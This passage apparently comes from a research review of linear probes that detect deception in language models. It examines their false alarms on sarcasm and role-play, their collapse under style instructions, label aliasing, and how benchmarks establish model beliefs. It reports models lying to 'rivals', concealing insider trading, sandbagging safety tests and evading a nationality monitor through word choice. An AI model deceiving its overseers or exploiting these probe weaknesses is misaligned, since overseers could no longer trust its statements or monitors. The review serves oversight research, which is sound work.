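*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) turned the recipe into a supervised probe. According to von Klinski and colleagues, the paper kept the training data almost unchanged, replaced "untruthful" with "dishonest" in the instruction, and fitted logistic regression to the activations of individual tokens. The default instructions tell the model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person making statements about the world. *Censored LLMs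 as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduces the probe on Llama 3.3 70B with activations from layer 22.

They also trained a probe on role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive. A third probe used a single question, "Are you being deceptive?", with the answers "Yes" and "No". Its results came out backwards, so they reversed its direction. A model's activations on a word like "deceptive" evidently don't reliably indicate which end of a direction should be labeled deceptive.

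The tests were much more realistic than the training data. In one, the model concealed insider trading, and in another it deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. Natarajan and colleagues report that the instruction-pair probe achieved an AUROC above 0.96 on such datasets, and *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reports 0.999 for the probe on Llama 3.3 70B. There was no obvious reason for a probe trained on unfinished factual statements about whales to work on insider trading, so these results are the best evidence that the training method captures something relevant to deception.

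According to Gupta and colleagues, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledge that their probes can detect topics related to deception rather than deception itself. The probes also sometimes gave high scores to completely honest responses.

Such errors can make a probe a poor monitor even when its AUROC is high. If 4% of honest responses score above every deceptive one and the other 96% score below every deceptive one, the AUROC is 0.96. But a cut-off that allows false alarms on only 1% of honest responses would be higher than every deceptive response's score, so the probe would catch none of them. Researchers therefore also measure the share of deceptive responses caught at a fixed false-alarm rate, often 1%. Even that rate can be too high when deception is rare. If 100 of 100,000 responses are deceptive, a probe that catches 95 of them at a 1% false-alarm rate would also flag 999 honest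 responses.

### What else the instruction changes

When the supplied response is true, a model told to be honest has followed its instruction and a model told to be dishonest has not. A probe that detects disobedience would therefore fit the training labels, at least where the model can foresee how the sentence will end. Von Klinski and colleagues tested for this by asking Llama 3.3 70B simple questions with a formatting rule. For "What is 7+6?", the correct answer broke the rule by using round brackets, and the wrong answer followed it. A lie detector should score the wrong answers as less honest. But the probe based on Zou and colleagues' training method had an AUROC of 0.069, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' version had 0.170, so both usually ranked wrong answers that followed the rule as more honest than correct answers that broke it. The training method can't be the only cause, because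 a truth probe trained on plain statements without instructions scored 0.070.

Someone told to pretend to be dishonest is also playing a role. In the persona tests by von Klinski and colleagues, both probes did well when only the false answers came from a persona, with AUROCs of 0.921 and 0.862. When both true and false answers followed the persona's prompt, the first probe's AUROC fell to 0.824 and the second's to 0.438. The two probes had nearly the same training examples, so the wording, the fitting method or the choice of layer must also have affected what they detected.

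An instruction to be dishonest may also make false endings more likely without any attempt to mislead, as in a game where the goal is to give wrong answers. If the model writes its own responses, the instruction can also change their style, so that deceptive answers might be shorter, more cautious or overly enthusiastic. Inserting the same responses under both instructions removes these differences from the text, but the model may still have prepared to write in a different style.

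The choice of layer is another reason for caution. Von Klinski and colleagues normally chose the earliest layer with the best score on validation data similar to the training data. For Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' instruction pairs, that rule would have selected layer 4 of 80. A property that is this easy to read at such an early layer looks more like a trace of the instruction than a plan to deceive. Von Klinski and colleagues instead chose layer 22, which was close to the original procedure, because it did best on a separate set of deceptive role-plays. Examples of deception from outside the training data therefore helped to select the probe.

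### Why the wording matters most

Natarajan and colleagues tested which of these choices matters most. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, varying the instruction pair, training facts, tokens and layer, and measured how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explained.

| Share of variation explained (%) | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6 | 71.0 |
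| Layer | 2.7 | 5.8 |
| Training facts | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Choice of tokens | 0.6 | 0.3 |

They conclude that the probes capture deceptive intent, since changing the instruction changes the intent while changing the facts changes only the content.

These percentages depend on how widely the experimenters varied each choice. Suppose instruction A gives AUROCs of 0.60 and 0.62 on two sets of training facts, and instruction B gives 0.80 and 0.82. The instruction then explains 99% of the variation. If B instead gives 0.61 and 0.63, the instruction explains only 20%, even though changing the facts still changes the AUROC by 0.02. Natarajan and colleagues wrote instructions for behaviours as different as forgery, evasion and telling white lies, but on Gemma 2 9B they tried only three layers, none early in the model. So we can't conclude from the table that layers are unimportant in general.

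The choice of training facts had little effect, even though one of the alternative training sets contained no facts and used only the activations of the markers that structure the conversation. If the probes needed to detect deception while the model was making a deceptive statement, this set should have performed much worse than the rest, and the choice of facts should have explained more of the variation. The result is easier to explain if the probes mainly detect a state that the instruction produces before the model has said anything. That state could be an intention or a memory of the instruction.

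Their evaluation on ten deception datasets gave weaker results than the original. On Gemma 2 9B, the default instruction pair had an average AUROC of 0.689. It scored highest, 0.984, on a game in which the model argues for a falsehood, and lowest, 0.374, on questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie about things they know. On deliberate underperformance it scored 0.518, close to chance. Choosing the best single pair using separate validation data raised the average only to 0.721.

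Natarajan and colleagues looked at individual MASK examples to see what was going wrong. In one, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems with the 737 MAX before the crashes. The default probe classified a truthful answer as deceptive, while a probe trained with instructions to state either the facts or their opposite got it right. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the default probe may treat telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. That would explain an AUROC below 0.5, and it resembles the confusion with disobedience that von Klinski and colleagues found. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the claim that the default probe detects deceptive intent.

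### Sarcasm, rehearsals and pirates

Gupta and colleagues tested intent more directly by running two of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes on responses that weren't meant to deceive. In some, Llama 3.3 70B was sarcastic about the Mona Lisa or played "Wrong Answers Only". In another, an actor rehearsing a scene recited a student's excuse, "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week". Gupta and colleagues labelled every response honest because nobody in these situations is meant to believe the falsehood.

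The probes classed 87% to 100% of the responses as deceptive on sarcasm, wrong answers, counterfactuals and recitals. They classed less than 36% as deceptive on translations and paraphrases of deceptive lines, and on statements by a visiting alien. The role-play probe classed 96% of the statements by a medieval peasant with false beliefs as deceptive, while the instruction-pair probe classed only 4% that way.

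The exact rates depend on the cut-off, but the differences between tests are useful. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the probes respond to role-play, false information or text related to deception. The translation results are evidence against the last explanation, at least on its own. One translation prompt includes an employee's false claim to be ill and mentions that deception could lead to disciplinary action, yet the probes gave most responses to such prompts low scores. Playing a part may matter more than the topic, since the actor and the translator both reproduce somebody else's lie but only the actor says it in character. The translations may instead have scored lower because the probe's score is an average over the whole response, and the responses in Gupta and colleagues' examples include a few sentences of ordinary commentary.

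The alien is a weaker test than it appears. In Gupta and colleagues' example, the alien correctly says that Russia is the largest country on the planet. If many of its statements were true, we can learn little from the low rate about how the probes treat honest falsehoods. The peasant is more informative, and the instruction-pair probe did well on that test.

Kumar tested whether deception probes still work when a model is told to answer in a particular style. He trained probes on Gemma 3 models of four sizes, using last-token activations from the models' own answers to 1,000 factual questions under honest and deceptive instructions. On new answers of the same kind, the AUROC was at least 0.998. He then added instructions such as "Respond entirely in the style of a pirate". On the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, the average AUROC over eight styles was 0.485, no better than chance.

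In a second experiment, Kumar added four styles to the training data and tested on the other four. The new probe averaged 0.983 on the 27-billion-parameter model. He attributes the failure entirely to narrow training data. But the second experiment also used a different layer, where the ordinary probe already did well.

| AUROC on styles absent from training, Gemma 3 27B | Ordinary probe, layer 27 | Ordinary probe, layer 34 | Probe with varied styles, layer 34 |
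|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespearean | 0.534 | 0.902 | 0.999 |
| Childlike | 0.441 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Slang | 0.476 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| Sarcastic | 0.489 | 0.793 | 0.932 |
| Average | 0.485 | 0.921 | 0.983 |

Most of the improvement came with the change of layer. The varied training data added 0.062, removing more than three quarters of the remaining distance to a perfect score, but this doesn't support the claim that training data explains the whole collapse. The table also doesn't support a general rule that larger models make probes more fragile. In this experiment, the ordinary probe on the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 0.916 on the same four styles, almost exactly the same as on the larger model.

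Kumar also suggests that the ordinary probes rely on stylistic features such as hedging and shorter responses. If so, a simple classifier based on the words of the answers should have picked up some of these features. But its AUROC, calculated from the gaps he reports, was only about 0.48 to 0.56, close to chance. Although such a classifier would miss some differences in style, its poor performance makes it more likely that the activations at the end of the answer still carry information about the instruction itself.

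When told to lie, the models still gave an answer containing the correct one in 29% to 41% of cases. The probes scored these answers as deceptive just as reliably as the successful lies, with AUROCs of 0.998 to 1.000 for both groups. Kumar infers that the probes detect the "deceptive prompt regime", the model's state under an instruction to deceive, whether or not it goes on to lie. His check for successful lies was crude. For example, it counted as a lie an answer that correctly named World War II, because the answer didn't contain "WWII". But the results for the two groups differ so little that a few such mistakes are unlikely to matter.

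### Intent or instruction

The results so far bear on whether an instruction-pair probe detects an intention to deceive or cues that the instruction happened to supply, such as a role to play, a conflict with orders or a change in style.

| Observation | Would intent explain it? | Would cues explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Probes trained on simple facts detect concealed insider trading | Yes | Only if the scenario supplies similar cues |
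| The instruction matters more than the facts | Yes | Yes |
| Failed lies score like successful ones | Yes, if the model was trying | Yes |
| Sarcasm and rehearsed lines score as deceptive | No | Yes |
| Translated lies mostly don't | Yes | Only if playing a part matters more than the topic |
| A truthful spokesperson scores as deceptive | No | Yes |
| A change of style makes the probe less accurate | No | Yes |

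The cue reading accounts for more of the table, partly because it is less specific. One can nearly always find some cue to explain a false alarm. The intent reading makes predictions that are easier to prove wrong, and several of them are wrong for the probes researchers have tested.

One could defend it by weakening "intent to deceive" to "intent to say something false". That would account for the sarcasm, the wrong answers and, with some stretching, the recital. But a sarcastic speaker who intends to say something false doesn't intend anyone to believe it, and the purpose of a monitor is to catch speakers who do. The weaker version also wouldn't explain the truthful spokesperson.

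Kumar thinks his results favour the view that the probe is a robust detector of the prompt regime, but he points out that the state the prompt produces could itself be an intention to deceive. To separate the two explanations, he proposes a dataset in which models deceive without an instruction to do so. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) compares deception with and without such an instruction. Probes trained on spontaneous deception had near-perfect accuracy on instructed deception, but probes trained on particular types of instructed deception did no better than chance on spontaneous deception.

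The cue reading would predict this asymmetry. Spontaneous deception involves no instruction to deceive, so a probe trained on it has to use some other feature, which may also be present when the model is following such an instruction. A probe trained on instructed deception can use the instruction itself and fail when it is missing. The good results on insider trading, where the model was not instructed to deceive anybody, are a reason not to generalise from one comparison. But that scenario also includes a role, pressure and a secret, so the most useful control would be an honest trader in the same scenario.

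### One kind of deception or several

Natarajan and colleagues argue that no single probe will detect every kind of deception. They wrote a pair of instructions for each of 16 types of deception, including bluffing, concealment, forgery and white lies, and built a probe from each pair. Choosing the best of the 16 probes for each dataset raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797, and the AUROC on the MASK questions from 0.374 to 0.697.

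This average overstates the probes' performance, because they chose each probe on the same data they used to score it. To check how much this mattered, they chose a probe on one half of a dataset and tested it on the other. The chosen probe came first again in 45% of trials, against 6.25% for a random choice, so the differences between probes are partly real. They also generated a new dataset for each type of deception. The matching probe was among the best three in 8 of 16 cases, and it beat the default probe in 12. Those datasets also contained instructions on how the model should behave, though worded differently, so they test whether a probe detects similar instructions at least as much as whether it detects a type of deception.

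The probes' scores fall into groups. Natarajan and colleagues calculated correlations between them across all the evaluation examples:

| Probes | Correlation within the group |
|---|---|
| Evasion, exaggeration, false alarm, forgery, trick, white lie | 0.84 to 0.97 |
| Bluff, concealment, impersonation, overt lie, partial truth, pressure | 0.52 to 0.90 |
| Backstabbing, hoax, pretence | 0.58 to 0.74 |
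| Counterfeit | On its own |
| Seven controls, such as joking, ignorance and role-play | 0.47 to 0.84 |

They interpret the groups as a small number of directions for deceptive intent. But the groups don't match the usual distinctions, such as the one philosophers draw between lying and misleading without a false statement. Evasion, which their instruction defines as avoiding an answer without outright lying, is in the same group as forgery and white lies, while overt lies are in another group with partial truths.

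The controls make the interpretation less secure because the control probes correlate with one another about as strongly as the probes in the second and third groups, even though joking and ignorance have little in common as behaviours. Two probes can produce similar scores because both respond to the length of an answer or the presence of a role. A high correlation is therefore good evidence that two probes detect much the same thing in these datasets, but it isn't evidence that they detect deception.

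Kumar's transfer results also suggest that deception probes detect several properties rather than one. On Gemma 3 27B, probes were almost perfect on the kind of deception they were trained on and poor on other kinds.

| AUROC by training data and test data | Instructed lies | Role-play | Statements that contradict belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
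| Statements that contradict belief | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Retraining the probes at the layer that suited the test data didn't help on average. The AUROC of 0.15 reflects a reversed ranking, which could happen if, for example, the probe tracks obedience and the honest responses in one dataset disobey the prompt.

Kumar's ordinary linear probe is a single direction, and it reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 on instructed lies. The first principal component reached only 0.61 to 0.80 on the same data, but this doesn't support his further claim that no single direction represents deception. As with contrast pairs, the direction of greatest variation need not be the most informative one. The failed transfer is better evidence, though it could mean either that the model represents several kinds of deception or that each probe learned a peculiarity of its own dataset.

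The evidence therefore counts against all of these probes detecting one property called "deception", though different kinds of deception may still have a property in common within the model. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, removing the direction that distinguished the two settings made the directions for spontaneous and instructed deception more similar. This would be expected if they shared a component that the difference between the settings had partly hidden.

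## Training data in which truth and the expected answer differ

A probe trained on a model that was instructed to be honest or dishonest could detect an intention to deceive or only the instruction, because both fit the probe's labels. A truth probe has a similar problem if the model should tell the truth in every example used to train the probe, because the true answer is then always the expected one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls this complete agreement between two labels "perfect aliasing" and shows that it can make a model look as if it had lost track of the truth.

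### Allies and rivals

In Jayabahu's experiments, the system prompt states a secret bit, for example "The access flag is currently set to 1". The user claims to be the model's ally or its rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite value. In the main experiments, each prompt also assigns a random letter to each value, such as K for 1 and L for 0, and the model answers with one letter. This separates the meaning of the answer from the character that expresses it.

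| Speaker | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are identical, so fitting a probe to either label produces the same probe. It could be described as a probe for either one. Similarly, a probe fitted only to affirmative statements could be described as a probe for truth or for the product of truth and polarity.

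On rival trials, the two names imply opposite scores. Take a random rival trial with a true bit of 1 and another with a true bit of 0, and call their probe scores *s*₁ and *s*₀. If the label is truth, the first trial is the positive example. If the label is the prescribed answer, the second is, because the model should answer 1 when the bit is 0. Counting ties as half,

AUROC for truth = P(*s*₁ > *s*₀) + ½P(*s*₁ = *s*₀)

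AUROC for the prescribed answer = P(*s*₀ > *s*₁) + ½P(*s*₁ = *s*₀)

Either *s*₁ is higher, *s*₀ is higher, or they tie, so the labels alone make the two AUROCs sum to one, whatever the model does. Suppose two trials with a bit of 1 score 0.2 and 0.6, and two with a bit of 0 score 0.5 and 0.9. The trial with a bit of 1 scores higher in one of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.25 for truth and 0.75 for the prescribed answer.

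### What a reversed score shows

Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards for true answers to allies and false answers to rivals, until it answered falsely on every rival trial tested. One probe, here called the ally probe, learned to predict the true bit from ally trials only, and a mixed probe learned to predict it from both kinds of trial. Both probes used final-layer activations at the last prompt token. The table gives their AUROCs for the true bit on held-out rival trials.

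| Model | False answers to rivals | Ally probe | Mixed probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, reward-trained (mean of three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, reward-trained | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instructed to lie to rivals | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, another reward-trained version | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
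| Mistral 7B, reward-trained | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The ally probe scored 0.006 because it ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round, which required information closely related to the bit. The score therefore does not show that Gemma had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

That information could still be the prescribed answer, which is the opposite of the bit on every rival trial. The mixed probe is better evidence that the activations also contained the bit. A prescribed answer of 1 means that the bit is 1 on ally trials and 0 on rival trials. No single weight on the prescribed answer fits both, and a weight on the speaker's role only shifts all the rival scores by the same amount, so a linear probe that fits both kinds of trial must use something else. Jayabahu did not keep the mixed probe's scores on held-out ally trials, so it is not certain that the mixed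 probe fits both. It is not just the ally probe reversed, though, because the cosine between the two directions was 0.53 to 0.59 in the four models compared, and opposite directions would have a cosine of −1.

The last two models in the table had learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, so that answer was false about half the time. The prescribed answer was still the opposite of the bit, so a probe that tracked the prescribed answer would have scored near zero. These ally probes must mostly have tracked the bit. The two reward-trained versions of Llama differed only in training step size and batch size, yet ally probes scored above chance on one and below chance on the other. So aliasing doesn't determine which property a probe tracks.

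The mixed probes scored perfectly, but some of their improvement may come from extra data. Mixed fitting used about 700 trials and ally fitting about 350, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers. The prompt also contains the bit, so the probe may be reading a copy of the input. And a probe can decode information that the model does not believe or use. At the layers and strengths tested, adding the mixed probe's direction to the reward-trained Gemma's activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful. Jayabahu also does not claim that aliasing caused the below-chance scores in other studies, such as Natarajan and colleagues'.

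### Refitted and frozen probes

Researchers who compare prompts or stages of training often fit a new probe for each one. Jayabahu tested this practice on Llama 3.1 8B with 15 wordings of the instruction about rivals, keeping the model's weights fixed and using a version of the game in which the model answers with the bit itself. Jayabahu fitted a probe on ally trials with one reference wording and froze it, then also refitted a probe for each of the other 14 wordings on that wording's own ally trials.

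| Instruction about rivals | False answers to rivals | Refitted probe | Frozen probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consider whether revealing the value is wise | 3% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Give the other value, to protect the true one | 86% | 0.471 | 0.989 |
| Always lie and never reveal the value, without exception | 80% | 0.080 | 0.986 |

Across all 14 wordings, the refitted probes' scores ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while the frozen probe's ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000. Someone who saw only the refitted probes' scores might conclude that the strictest instruction made the model hide the truth. On that wording, both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, so no test on ally trials could have revealed their disagreement.

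An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an activation has one entry for the true bit and one for the prescribed answer, each positive for 1 and negative for 0. An ally trial with a bit of 1 produces (3, 1) under the reference wording and (2, 3) under the strict wording. Penalised logistic regression gives more weight to the larger entry, so the frozen probe has direction (3, 1) and the refitted one (2, 3). On a strict ally trial with a bit of 1, the frozen probe scores 9 and the refitted one 13, so both are right. On the matching rival trial, the bit is still 1 but the prescribed answer is 0, so the activation is (2, −3). The frozen probe scores 6 − 3 = 3, which is right, and the refitted one scores 4 − 9 = −5, which is wrong.

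In this example, the activations change as well as the probe. The activations changed in Llama too. From layer 16 onwards, changing the wording moved them further on rival trials than on ally trials, for all 14 wordings. A refitted probe's score reflects changes in both the activations and the probe. Freezing the probe leaves only the change in activations, but a frozen probe can fail even when the activations still contain the information. Jayabahu applied a mixed probe from the game with a stated bit to a version where the model had to work the bit out. On the reward-trained Gemma, the probe's AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while probes refitted on the new version reached 1.000.

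In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) drew too strong a conclusion from their probes' accuracy. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B to judge statements under truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions. For each instruction, they trained new probes to predict the "True" or "False" that the model was told to output, and the probes did well under all three. They argue that one plane in the middle layers separates the two outputs under every instruction, and infer that the model's factual signal survives. But the probes were trained separately, so each could use a different plane. Under the deceptive instruction, the label is also the exact opposite of the truth, so a successful probe could be detecting either the fact or the planned answer.

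### Models trained to make mistakes for Bob

The game has only one kind of question, whereas Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) studied the same ambiguity on 12 datasets in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each dataset separately, producing 96 models. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it mentioned "Bob". For example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts 21 + 32 = 63 and rejects 53. When asked whether a city is a capital, he answers according to whether it is the largest city in its region.

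Mallen and colleagues trained probes to predict Alice's answers on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. They point out that probes trained this way could learn to predict either the correct answer or "what the model will output". Alice and Bob often agree, so one analysis uses only the questions on which they differ. On those questions, a probe that always matches the correct answer gets an AUROC of 1, and one that always matches Bob's answer gets 0.

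They measured transfer against a floor and a ceiling. The floor is how well a probe for Bob's answers predicts the truth on Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is how well a probe for correct answers does on Alice's. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap between them. In a harder test, they trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The floor was then 0.53, the ceiling 0.87 and the best probe 0.79, so that probe recovered roughly three quarters of the gap. Most of these probes are therefore better described as tracking the correct answer than the model's output.

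Probes on middle layers usually gave the correct answer on Bob's prompts, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore choose the earliest layer where the probe's improvement over chance is at least 95% of its maximum across layers. If the best AUROC is 0.90, they take the first layer that reaches 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.88. The calculation needs only the kind of data the probe was trained on, so it can be used when nobody has labels for the untruthful cases. However, they prefer early layers partly because they saw how probes behaved on Bob's prompts.

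Jayabahu's results fit this pattern. In every model for which Jayabahu plots a reversed ally probe layer by layer, the probe scored 1.000 on rival trials at some earlier layer. In one run on Gemma, its score had fallen to 0.354 at layer 26 of 42 and 0.008 at layer 27. The 0.006 is therefore a result about the last layer, where the model is about to produce its answer. An experimenter who had chosen a middle layer might not have noticed the ambiguity.

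Mallen and colleagues also trained probes on Bob's prompts with correct labels, which is similar to adding labelled rival trials. On hard questions, these probes reached an AUROC of 0.862 using final-layer activations, compared with 0.867 for Alice's prompts. Fine-tuning had therefore changed the model's output without removing the information about which answers were correct.

Contrast-consistent search rarely followed Bob's output, but it was less accurate overall and recovered only 54% of the gap in the harder test. It recovered 15% when Mallen and colleagues trained it on all the questions, including Bob's. This weakens Burns's reply to Roger that researchers can always train the method on the questions they want answered.

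"Untruthful" may be the wrong word for Bob's answers to some prompts. Several datasets contain questions of the form "Does Bob think that this city is the capital?", and if Bob confuses capitals with large cities, the model's "Yes" may correctly report what he thinks. The experiments still show that the facts about cities and sums remain available when the model outputs something else, but they are weaker evidence about models that try to mislead someone.

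### Correct answers that the model rejects

Labelled examples of disagreement were enough to recover the truth in the game and in Bob's prompts, but they may not be enough when the model has to judge its own work. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) separated whether an answer is correct from whether the model later judges it correct. Four models with at most 14 billion parameters answered each maths problem or question about film actors eight times. When a model gave both right and wrong answers to a question, Lu picked one of each and asked the same model whether it believed each answer. Lu counted only confident judgements, in which the probability of "Yes" was at least 70% or at most 30%.

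Correct answers that the model rejects and wrong answers that it endorses help show whether a probe follows truth or the model's judgement. Lu built a probe using only correctness labels, by subtracting the average activation for wrong answers from the average for correct ones. The activations were taken before the model was asked for its judgement. The probe still followed the model's own judgement, tending to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct answers that it rejected in all eight transfers between maths and films. AUROCs for this ordering ranged from 0.567 to 0.874.

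Lu then tried to isolate correctness by comparing correct and wrong answers within the endorsed group and within the rejected group, and averaging the two differences. The resulting direction had a below-chance AUROC for correctness, from 0.167 to 0.441, on the conflicting cases in the other domain. Even on new questions from the same domain, it beat chance in only one of eight cases.

One possible reason is that self-judgement is a matter of degree. Suppose the model's average confidence is 0.95 for correct endorsed answers, 0.85 for wrong endorsed ones, 0.20 for correct rejected ones and 0.10 for wrong rejected ones. The model is 0.10 more confident in correct answers in both groups, so Lu's "correctness" direction would still point towards confidence. It would rank wrong endorsed answers (0.85) above correct rejected ones (0.20). The activations may also contain little about correctness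 beyond the model's own assessment, whereas in Jayabahu's game the prompt supplies the bit. Even when a dataset separates two labels perfectly, a probe may not find the intended property, because the model may not represent it in a form the probe can read.

These results come from a selected set of confident judgements, so they don't show how often ordinary correctness probes go wrong. Lu tested only directions built from averages, and a probe fitted another way might do better.

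### Listing the rivals

These studies suggest a general method in which the experimenter lists the properties that could have produced the training labels and records the label each property would give to every example. If two properties give the same label to every example, the experimenter adds examples on which they differ and labels them for the intended property. If the two labels differ on only 1% of trials and a test needs 25 disagreements, the experimenter should expect to collect 25/0.01 = 2,500 trials.

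Jayabahu applied this method several times over. Each change to the game dealt with another property that would have fitted the labels.

| Rival to the true bit | Change that separates them |
|---|---|
| The character the model outputs | Random letters on every trial |
| The prescribed answer | Rival trials |
| The digit stated in the prompt | A bit that the model must infer |
| Which of two quantities is larger | Comparison rules in both directions |
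| The wording of particular prompts | Tests on new templates |

In the inferred version, a prompt might state that queue P holds 74 items and queue Q holds 21, and that the bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q. The bit is then 0, but that value is not stated in the prompt. On a Gemma 2 9B instructed to lie to rivals, mixed probes stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24. When the prompt stated the bit, they reached 1.000 by layer 4. The delay is evidence that the probes at later layers were not reading a copy of the input.

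The comparison rule could have introduced a new case of aliasing, because if the rule is always "greater than", the bit only records which quantity is larger. Probes trained with only that rule reached 1.000 at layer 8. On trials with the opposite rule, they scored 0.000 at layers 16 and 20 but 0.939 at layer 28, so again the ambiguous labels did not determine what the probe found. Probes trained with both rules scored 0.93 to 0.98 on new templates from layer 28 onwards.

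This version removes one objection to the main result but doesn't reproduce that result. In one run, the instructed Gemma lied on only about 55% of rival trials and answered 73% of ally trials correctly. Three attempts to reward a model for lying about an inferred bit failed to produce a model that told allies the truth and lied to rivals.

Data that would be labeled differently under two concepts can also show that neither describes the probe well. Ying and colleagues asked for a dishonest speaker and counted true statements as lies. With these labels, a probe that tracked truth should have had an AUROC near 0, and a probe that tracked the user's expectation should have had an AUROC near 1. Their near-chance result fits neither, unless the request for dishonesty changed the activations so much that the probes no longer worked.

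A new example excludes a rival only if the rival's label for it differs from the true label, so an experimenter can deliberately exclude only the rivals that somebody has thought of. More varied data may exclude others by luck, but nobody would know which. Even after all the changes in the table, the true bit always equals "what the prompt implies". Separating those two would take prompts that contain false information about something that exists outside the game, and the secret bit exists only within it.

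The experimenter also needs correct labels for the cases where truth and the expected answer differ. Jayabahu points out that someone monitoring a model whose deception has gone unnoticed may have no labelled examples of it. A reversed score can at least show the experimenter that a rival is missing from the list. But the experimenter won't detect a rival that also agrees with the truth on the test set, because the probe's score will be perfect.

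## How a test set decides what the model believed

To measure how well a lie detector works, an experimenter needs both lies and honest statements, correctly labelled. Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes, so labelling it requires knowing what the model believed. But if the experimenter could always tell what the model believed, there would be little need for a detector. In *Did you lie?*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) call this "a form of circularity".

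Experimenters usually establish the belief by another method, such as asking the same question when the model has no reason to lie. The test set then contains only lies that this other method can expose. Suppose a model tells 100 lies and the method exposes 60 of them. If a detector catches 54 of those 60 but only 10 of the other 40, it will appear to catch 90% of lies when it catches 64%. The excluded lies may well be harder to detect, since a model that hides a belief from one method may also hide it from another.

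The experimenter also has to assume that the model's belief stayed the same when the context changed. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that this assumption can be wrong. They consider the lack of trustworthy examples the main obstacle to research on detecting deception.

### Reflexes, roles and instructions

Smith and colleagues want to detect strategic deception, but much of what looks like strategic deception may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden has misled its owner about needing the toilet, but it may only have learned that whining opens the door. One test is whether the dog gives up when the owner is clearly sceptical. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice has probably learned this kind of reflex.

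Other cases are harder to classify. Training rewarded one model for summarising loan applications in ways that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model began to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language. We can't tell from the summaries alone whether it planned to conceal its reasons or just learned which words to use.

Role-play causes a different problem. In one test scenario, the model plays a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that everything was secure, although the prompt implied otherwise. It described its own rigid posture and unflinching face, which suggests that it was writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write prompts like this, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.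 They acknowledge that such questions may draw attention to the scenario's artificiality. The answers show that Gemini can recognise the fiction when asked, but not that it did so while speaking to the President.

A model may also give a false answer as a way of following instructions. The 2025 benchmark Liars' Bench, by Kretschmar and colleagues, includes a setting in which the user claims that a correct answer will help to build a biological weapon. An early version also told the model to answer with only a single letter. Smith and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. This explanation suggests that the model was not trying to deceive the user, unless it was bad at deception.

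A test set for lies can leave out intent, but it still needs a test for belief.

### Asking the model when nothing is at stake

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), the source of the White House scenario, defines a belief as a model's consistent answer when it is under no pressure to lie. Each example contains a proposition, such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%". One prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact. Separately, the experimenters ask about it neutrally three times, and for yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions. A judge model converts each answer into a value for the proposition, and a program compares the values. If the neutral answers are consistent and the answer under pressure contradicts them, the answer under pressure counts as a lie. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, the benchmark treats the model as having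 "no belief", so its answer under pressure can't count as a lie.

Ren and colleagues also took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether its earlier answer had been true. Its replies agreed with their labels in 83.6% of the clear cases. They interpret this as the model acknowledging its lies. But an actor offstage would also agree that his lines were false, so the result is stronger evidence that the model knew the facts than that it tried to deceive anyone.

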